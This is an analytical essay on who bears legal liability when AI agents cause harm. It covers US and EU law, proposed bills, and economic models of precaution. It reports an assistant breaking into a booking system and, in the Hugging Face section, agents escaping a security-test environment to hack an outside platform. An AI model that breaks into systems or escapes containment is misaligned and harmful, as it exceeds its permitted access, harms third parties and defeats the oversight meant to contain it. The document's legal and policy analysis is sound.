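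The user's civil liability depends on whether he was careless. If he switched off the assistant's approval steps, or had already seen it bypass a login, a jury might well find that he was. If he only typed one sentence into a popular product, it probably wouldn't. Criminal law fits even less well, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, requires intent, and the user didn't intend a break-in. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

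### The same case in Europe

On the facts Axios reported, the directive would provide no compensation. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the booking company. The directive covers only death, injury, property damage and loss of data not used professionally, so it doesn't cover losing a place in a class.

The member who collapsed would have a much better case than in the United States. She could claim against the scaffold company as the assistant's manufacturer. If she presented a plausible case, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. The court would have to presume a defect if the company refused, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. Booking a class is certainly a foreseeable use of the assistant, and a break-in is a fairly obvious malfunction.

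The model is a component within the scaffold company's control, so the model's maker would be jointly liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The member could collect the full damages from whichever company had more money. The model maker could defend itself by showing that the assistant's design was at fault, and the dispute would then depend on the same experiments as in the American case.

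The browser's legal treatment depends on who added it. If the scaffold company supplied or approved it, the browser is a component, but its maker is liable only if it is defective. If the user found it in a public registry, the scaffold company probably never consented to it, and an unpaid volunteer who wrote it would be exempt. The user isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against him would fall under national law on fault. His carelessness wouldn't reduce what the two companies owe the member.

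| Party | United States, under the Restatement and negligence law | European Union, under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Liable if the model is itself defective, or if the company helped design the assistant | Jointly liable if the model is defective and made the assistant defective |
| Scaffold maker | Liable for a defect in the assistant, including one from the model | Liable as manufacturer, without proof of carelessness |
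| Tool maker | Probably not liable for a generic browser | Liable only for a defective tool; unpaid open-source authors are exempt |
| User | Liable if careless | Outside the directive; national law applies |

Neither system offers much help to the person who lost her place, even though that loss is the harm Axios reported. Financial losses and minor disruption may turn out to be the most common damage agents cause.

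### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal product liability bill, the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It declares AI systems to be products and would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill is based partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative, business-friendly group.

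A claimant could win against a *developer* by proving any one of these:

- The developer didn't take reasonable care with the design, and this caused the harm. The claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design.
- The developer didn't take reasonable care to provide warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The product broke an express promise.
- The product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when used, or foreseeably misused. In this case the developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

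The bill defines "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product, so a company couldn't defend itself by saying it never meant its model to learn to break into websites.

The bill treats a deployer, which includes an ordinary user, as a developer only if the deployer substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. A change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The maker of a general-purpose model anticipates that users will connect it to a browser, so the maker would usually stay liable for any resulting harm.

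In the fitness-class case, the user would almost certainly not be liable, since booking a class is an intended use of a personal assistant. The model maker and the scaffold maker would both count as developers, because the bill defines an AI system to include nearly any software that makes or facilitates decisions. The bill also counts financial injury as harm and lets companies sue, so the bumped customer and the booking company would both have a claim. It covers a considerably broader range of losses than the European directive, but requires claimants to prove more.

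When a developer and a deployer both contribute to a harm, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable", but only "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is a curious rule, because joint and several liability ordinarily means that each defendant owes the whole amount. Suppose an injured person loses $100,000, of which a model maker caused 40 percent and a company that modified the model caused 60 percent, and the second company is bankrupt. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the injured person could recover the full $100,000 from the model maker. If the bill's limit applies as written, they could recover only $40,000.

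| Rule | Model maker pays | Loss left with the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| The bill's wording, read literally | $40,000 | $60,000 |

A separate rule covers part of this risk by letting the claimant hold the deployer liable if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Nothing requires a solvent developer to cover for a bankrupt deployer. A small business that licenses a foreign model would therefore carry the risk that its supplier disappears, although the bill requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

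### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to cover break-ins by agents, with both criminal and civil liability. According to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

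Hawley has described the bill somewhat differently, as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, while a company can lack reasonable safeguards through ordinary carelessness. Imprisoning people for ordinary carelessness would be a severe change to a law that now requires intent.

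In the fitness-class case, the user would probably not be liable because he did not know that the agent would hack anything. The model maker's liability would depend almost entirely on its safeguards. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about that ability.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which she released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026 (Targeted News Service), goes further on the question of care. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The booking company is one such third party. It never chose the agent or agreed to anyone's terms, and it may be unable to find out what precautions the developer took.

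### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill for state legislatures that would apply only to very large harms. It would hold a developer strictly liable if its model caused any of these, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
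- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Because the bill adds up harms over a year, many small incidents could reach the threshold. For example, 50,000 incidents that each did $20,000 of property damage would total $1 billion, though the fitness class would add little to such a total.

Under the bill, only frontier developers, those whose general-purpose models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, would be liable. The bill would exempt deployers, integrators, toolmakers and users, and void contracts that make them cover a frontier developer's losses. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each would owe the full amount but could recover a share from the others according to how much of the harm each caused. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. A developer that published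 a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of that model.

The institute bases this on the old rule for ultra-hazardous activities such as blasting. A company that uses explosives pays for the damage even if it was careful, because care doesn't remove the danger. The institute argues that frontier AI is dangerous in the same way, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

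For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute's (2026) companion bill would use ordinary product liability. It would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model, and it would allow joint liability along the chain. Courts would have to decide whether adding a scaffold and some tools counts as substantial alteration and so ends the developer's responsibility. If they decided that it does, the bill would come close to the component-parts doctrine.

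| Proposal | Who is liable | What the claimant must prove about fault | Fitness class as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or a dangerous defect | Probably covers the model and scaffold makers |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of agents that hack | No reasonable safeguards, for developers; knowledge and recklessness, for operators | Covers a developer without reasonable safeguards |
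| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Nothing; reasonable care is no defence | Probably covers the developer |
| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Frontier developers | Nothing, if the harm is catastrophic | Covers nobody |

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to these bills is that they would slow American companies down. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy, and Republicans at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 warned against falling behind China. The Senate Judiciary Committee replies in a summary of the AI LEAD Act that the bill only holds companies accountable for their choices and doesn't prescribe steps they must take. This reply works better for the AI LEAD Act than for the CLAIM Act, under which a developer would still pay even if it had made every sensible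 choice.

A legal blog, Drug & Device Law (2025), complains that the AI LEAD Act's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. The bill does state as fact that chatbots exploited teenagers who later died. The criticism of the findings is fair, but it doesn't apply to the rules, because each claimant would still have to prove a case.

Others doubt that Congress needs to act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the September hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. But he also thought the intent requirement limits hacking law, and he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Ryan Calo of the University of Washington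 told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Much of the case for strict liability depends on whether victims can prove fault without seeing inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that they often can. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong with it without examining its data. The AI LEAD Act similarly lets a court infer a defect from an incident that ordinarily results from one, unless other causes were solely responsible.

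That inference is less useful when several companies built the product. An agent that breaks into a booking system has plainly gone wrong, but the break-in alone doesn't show whether the fault was in the model or in the scaffold's permissions. A court could fairly infer a defect in the finished assistant and hold the scaffold company liable. It would need much more evidence to hold the model maker liable. Joint liability lets the victim be paid before the companies argue over whose component was at fault, but it works only if each company's liability has been established in some other way, or if the law no longer requires that.

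The Future of Life Institute's bill handles this problem by making only the developer liable. That is simple for victims, and frontier developers usually have the most money. But a scaffold company that removed every approval step and connected its agent to a power station would owe nothing under the bill, though it could still face a negligence claim because the bill leaves existing law in place. The exemption still seems too generous to companies that know better than anyone what their agents can reach.

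Several proposals also try to stop companies from shifting liability by contract. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers' contracts commonly push responsibility onto smaller customers. The AI LEAD Act would make such terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability. LawAI, a research institute, has recommended that Congress consider similar limits along with joint and several liability. Insurance and indemnity clauses have a legitimate use between large companies that can each assess the risk, but they are harder to defend when a start-up has to accept them to get access to a model.

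The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares tort liability with two alternatives: legal immunity for companies that adopt approved safeguards, and a no-fault fund that compensates victims directly. The report recommends studying combinations of the three. A fund would suit the bumped customer because her loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

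### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI had trained the model and also ran the agents and the environment that was supposed to contain them, so it was the model maker, the scaffold maker and the deployer. A plaintiff would not need the component-parts doctrine to decide which of the three to sue.

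Product liability law fits the case badly for a different reason. OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them. The Restatement applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and under the European directive a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. Even the AI LEAD Act, which covers systems that a developer builds for its own use, requires a claimant alleging a defective design to show that a better one was possible "at the time of sale or distribution". The Hawley–Murphy bill has no obvious gap of this kind, because it concerns the hacking itself.

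More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios. California sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

California has a reasonable argument on foreseeability. The evaluation was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that a capable agent might attack the barriers around it. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were inadequate, because the industry has no settled standard for containing such agents. Calo says the same of reasonable AI safety practice in general. OpenAI could argue that its precautions matched those of its competitors, but a court might answer that a whole industry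 can be careless, as American judges have held in other fields since the 1930s.

The case could establish how carefully a developer must contain an agent that it is still testing. Rossini (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. A ruling for California would narrow one of those gaps. It would not settle how to divide a loss among companies that each built part of an agent, because in this case one company built and ran the whole agent.

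## Economic models of who should take precautions

Liability rules affect who takes precautions as well as who pays. Economists compare these rules by adding what people spend on precautions to the *expected harm* that remains (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability), and they look for the rule with the lowest total. That rule usually leaves some preventable accidents, because at some point another safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents.

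### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularised the idea that the law should make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay for an accident in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. This is the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. When an agent broke into a fitness-class booking system, the cheapest cost avoider was probably the company that sold the assistant, because it could have made the agent ask its user first.

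Under an older test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a court decides whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed an easier test, in which the court doesn't weigh the precaution against the risk itself but asks which party was better placed to do so and act on the answer. That party pays for the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly advise legislators to find "the actor best positioned to prevent" a harm.

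The least-cost avoider idea works best when a single precaution is enough. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges on a collision course. If either turns, the other doesn't need to. The paper calls this *alternative care* and contrasts it with *joint care*, where one party's precautions make the other's more useful.

### Harms that need care from two parties

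Many accidents are less likely if both sides are careful. Shavell (2002) illustrates this in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* with drivers and cyclists. Suppose an accident costs 100 and happens 15 percent of the time if nobody takes care. Care costs the driver 3 and the cyclist 2. If only the cyclist takes care, the probability falls to 12 percent and the expected total cost, including care, is 14. If only the driver does, the probability falls to 10 percent and the total is 13. If both do, it falls to 6 percent and the total is 11. The driver is the cheapest cost avoider, but a law that relied on the driver alone would cost 2 more than one that led both to take care.

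Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and therefore takes care, but the cyclist, who expects full compensation, has no financial reason to. (Shavell notes that this is less true of injuries, which money may not fully make up for.) Under a *negligence* rule, the driver pays only after failing to take reasonable care. The driver takes care to avoid paying, and the cyclist takes care because the cyclist bears the losses when the driver has been careful. Strict liability also leads both to take care if careless cyclists lose their compensation.

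Negligence also has drawbacks. A court has to find out how careful the driver was and decide how careful the driver should have been, which usually depends on what the cyclist could have done. Drivers also have no legal incentive to improve anything the court can't observe, such as how often they check the mirror. A court could easily check whether an AI company had an approval step, but would find it much harder to judge how carefully the company had tested its model.

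### One developer and many applications

A model developer's position differs from a driver's because one precaution can protect thousands of products. Suppose each application built on a model has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The developer can install a safeguard once, for $20,000, that cuts the probability to 5 percent in every application. Each application builder can install its own for $15,000, which cuts the probability to 4 percent. With both safeguards, it falls to 1 percent. For *n* applications, the total costs are:

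- nobody takes precautions: $100,000 × *n*
- developer only: $20,000 + $50,000 × *n*
- builders only: $55,000 × *n*
- both: $20,000 + $25,000 × *n*

| Who takes precautions | 1 application | 4 applications | 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | $400,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Developer only | $70,000 | $220,000 | $5,020,000 |
| Builders only | $55,000 | $220,000 | $5,500,000 |
| Both | $45,000 | $120,000 | $2,520,000 |

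With one application, the builder is the cheapest cost avoider. The builder and the developer cost the same at four applications, and the developer is cheaper beyond that. But at 100 applications, choosing the developer over the builder saves only $480,000, while having both take precautions saves another $2.5 million.

These figures are invented, and the case for using both safeguards depends on the 1 percent figure, which assumes that each is good at catching what the other misses. If they failed independently, together they would leave a probability of 10% × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 percent. Using both would then cost $55,000 for a single application, the same as the builder's safeguard alone. With 100 applications, using both would still be by far the cheapest option, at $3.52 million. If the two safeguards failed for the same reasons and left 4 percent, the developer's $20,000 safeguard would not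 reduce the risk any further.

The developer's advantage also depends on its safeguard not damaging the products. If a filter like Fable 5's blocks enough harmless requests to cost each application $5,000 in lost business, the developer-only total becomes $20,000 + $55,000 × *n*, which exceeds the builders-only total for any number of applications. Having both take precautions still costs much less than relying on either alone, at $3.02 million for 100 applications.

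The liability rule determines which of these totals results. With 100 applications, if only the developer pays for harm, it installs its safeguard but the builders don't install theirs, and the total is $5.02 million. If only the builders pay, only they install safeguards, and the total is $5.5 million. Shavell's negligence rule, with the builder in the cyclist's place, gives a lower total. The developer pays for harm if it has no safeguard, and otherwise the builder pays. The developer therefore spends $20,000 on its safeguard, and each builder spends $15,000 to cut its expected liability from $50,000 to $10,000, for a total of $2.52 million.

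Splitting every loss equally is simpler but can discourage the developer from installing a worthwhile safeguard. With one application, the developer's $20,000 safeguard cuts the expected harm by $30,000 once the builder has installed its own. The developer would save only half of that, $15,000, so it would install the safeguard only if there were two or more applications.

In principle, contracts could correct a poor liability rule. If only the builders pay for harm, the developer's $20,000 safeguard would save each of 100 builders $30,000, or $3 million in total, so they could pay the developer to install it. In practice, a small builder usually accepts standard terms and has little way to check how well a developer's safeguard works.

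A builder may not know who the cheapest cost avoider is, because in this example the answer changes at four applications and a builder rarely knows how many others use the same model. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that such ignorance weakens liability when either party could prevent the accident. Each party's care also protects the other from being sued, so each does too little and hopes the other will do more. They call this a "tragedy of common safety". A regulator can avoid it by fining anyone who skips a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. However, they assume an ideal regulator and set aside the danger that companies will influence it.

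### Defendants who cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to be careful when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. If a builder with $200,000 causes $1,000,000 of harm, it loses $200,000 and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $800,000. Economists call such a defendant *judgment-proof*.

In the example, suppose builders are strictly liable, the developer has installed its safeguard, and a builder owns assets worth *A*, less than the full $1,000,000. The builder's own safeguard cuts its chance of losing everything from 5 percent to 1 percent, so it is worth buying only if

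0.04 × *A* > $15,000, or *A* > $375,000

Without the developer's safeguard, the builder's safeguard would cut the probability of harm by six percentage points, and a builder with more than $250,000 would buy it. The developer's safeguard therefore makes poor builders less careful, because it leaves them less risk to remove.

Negligence works somewhat better here. A careful builder owes no damages, so the safeguard removes the whole 5 percent risk of paying them, and a builder with more than $300,000 would buy it. A builder with less would not buy it under either rule, although it would prevent $40,000 of expected harm.

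Lawmakers can require builders to carry insurance. An insurer that covers the full loss and checks for the safeguard would charge a builder about $40,000 more for going without it, which gives the builder a strong reason to install it. If the insurer can't check, it charges every builder the same premium, and builders lose that incentive. Lawmakers can also make the developer cover what a bankrupt builder owes, as under joint liability, which gives the developer a reason to choose its customers carefully.

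Even the richest developers are judgment-proof against a large enough disaster, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. For harms of that size, the threat of a lawsuit can't replace a rule that applies beforehand.

### The upstream and downstream safety game

Rules that apply beforehand have a problem too, because companies respond to one another's duties. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, model this as a game. A "generalist", the model's developer, produces a general-purpose model, and a "domain specialist", the application builder, adapts it for a market such as medicine. The product has two qualities, performance α and safety β. The game runs in this order:

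1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, θ_G for the developer and θ_D for the builder. Zero means no rule.
2. The developer brings the model to performance α₀ and safety β₀, with β₀ ≥ θ_G, or drops out.
3. The builder raises it to α₁ and β₁, with β₁ ≥ θ_D, or drops out. It can add to either quality but not reduce it.
4. The product earns revenue. The developer receives a share δ and the builder receives the rest. If either dropped out, both get nothing.

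Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of what it added:

developer's payoff = δ(r_α α₁ + r_β β₁) − K_G(α₀, β₀)

builder's payoff = (1 − δ)(r_α α₁ + r_β β₁) − K_D(α₁ − α₀, β₁ − β₀)

K(x, y) = c_αα x² + 2c_αβ xy + c_ββ y²

r_α and r_β measure how much customers will pay for performance and safety. Costs rise with the square of effort, so each improvement is more expensive than the last. Each firm has its own cost coefficients c. If c_αβ is positive, safety work makes performance work more expensive, and if it is negative, each makes the other cheaper.

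An earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), also treats safety by itself, which makes the main result easier to see. If costs and prices are set to 1 and the firms share revenue equally, the developer's payoff is ½β₁ − β₀² and the builder's is ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². Without any rule, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, the point at which a little more would cost as much as it earns. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 0.1875.

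Now suppose the regulator requires the builder alone to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds without the rule. The developer can now contribute nothing to safety, because the builder must reach 0.49 anyway or earn nothing. The builder complies because it still makes a small profit of 0.0049. The developer's payoff rises to 0.245, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

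The same equations give these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety levels | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Builder 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Builder 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Builder 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.50 and builder 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

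A minimum safety level for the builder reduces safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. The largest drop, about a quarter, occurs just above 0.375. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by not changing its behavior, and above 0.5, the rule guarantees more safety than the market provided. The harmful range narrows if the developer gets less of the revenue. With a 20 percent share, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5.

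The last row of the table shows the paper's other main result, that with suitable minimums for both firms, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both earn more. A rule that binds both lets each rely on the other, which a mere promise would not do. If the developer did its 0.50 voluntarily, the builder would add only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125, less than if it had never tried.

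In the full game, Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the builder alone, just below the safety level that the firms would reach without rules, backfires whenever both firms' costs satisfy

c_αβ < the smallest of √(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α and c_ββ r_α / r_β

For a rule to backfire, safety and performance must not conflict so much that a firm would pursue one and neglect the other, because a rule can't reduce safety if the market already produces none. A rule on the developer alone never backfires. Rules can still backfire when the firms renegotiate their revenue shares after the regulator announces the rule, but in those simulations few rules were harmful and the loss of safety was modest. Rules that helped both firms were more common.

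In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a builder-only rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. He argues that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent a harm miss the point. In the worked example, using both safeguards costs about half as much as using the better one alone, which supports him. But looking for the best-placed actor can still make sense when a legislature has the time or votes for only one rule.

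Whether a real rule would backfire is much harder to say, because the paper presents its results as possibilities in a model and doesn't measure the effects of actual regulation. It does offer comparisons, including two American rulings from the 1990s. One court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated content, while another found that CompuServe, which didn't moderate, was not liable. Those rulings gave online services a reason to moderate less, which is part of why Congress intervened. But the case only loosely resembles the model, because no downstream company was doing more to compensate.

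Several features of the AI market probably make backfiring less likely than in the game. A developer with thousands of customers, only a few of them under a safety rule, would sell less to the others if it neglected safety. Builders could also switch to a competing developer, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. The game measures safety on a single scale, so the builder can always make up for safety the developer left out. But a real builder may be unable to find a flaw inside someone else's model. If an inspector would notice the flaw, the builder can't sell the product and the developer loses its share, so the developer has a reason to fix the model. Otherwise, the builder complies only on paper, and the product is worse than the game predicts.

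### What the models leave out

All of these models treat harm as an accident whose probability falls as people spend more on preventing it. Laufer and colleagues count misuse as a kind of harm, but none of their players is trying to cause it. An attacker looks for the weakest product. If 99 of the 100 builders install their safeguards and one doesn't, expected accident losses rise by only 4 percent, from $1,000,000 to $1,040,000. But an attacker who finds the unprotected application is five times as likely to succeed there as against a protected one. A safeguard in the underlying model is therefore more useful against attackers than average losses would indicate, because it covers every application, including the careless builder's.

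That argument fails when anyone can download the model's weights and remove the safeguard. The game excludes this case because its builder can only add safety. In the worked example, if users removed the developer's safeguard in just 10 of the 100 applications, the developer-only total would rise to $5.52 million, more than the total when relying on the builders. Honest builders have little reason to remove the safeguard, so the 10 would probably include the most dangerous applications.

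The game also doesn't explain why a developer that gives away its weights invests at all. In the simple version without a rule, a developer's safety work equals half its revenue share, so a developer that earns nothing from an application would do no safety work. Yet companies do publish strong models for free, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. They must have other motives, perhaps reputation or sales of related services, and the game can't predict how they would react to a rule.

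The liability models also assume that a court can tell who caused the harm. Suppose victims can prove which application caused their loss in only a fraction *q* of cases. With the developer's safeguard in place, a builder's own safeguard saves it $40,000 × *q*, which is less than the $15,000 cost if *q* is below 37.5 percent. A developer liable for the same harms in 100 applications would save $3 million × *q*, so it would still install its safeguard if victims could prove their case 1 percent of the time. As causation becomes harder to prove, small builders therefore stop installing safeguards long before a large developer does.

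A court could in theory make up for this by raising damages. If victims succeed in a quarter of cases, a builder that owes four times the loss faces the right incentive on average. But that means $4,000,000 for a $1,000,000 harm, and the builders who most need the incentive are the least able to pay. A fine for lacking a required safeguard avoids both problems, since it can be small and nobody has to trace an injury. However, the regulator has to know which safeguard to require. In the worked example, that depends on how often the two safeguards fail together, which the regulator could learn only by testing the combination.
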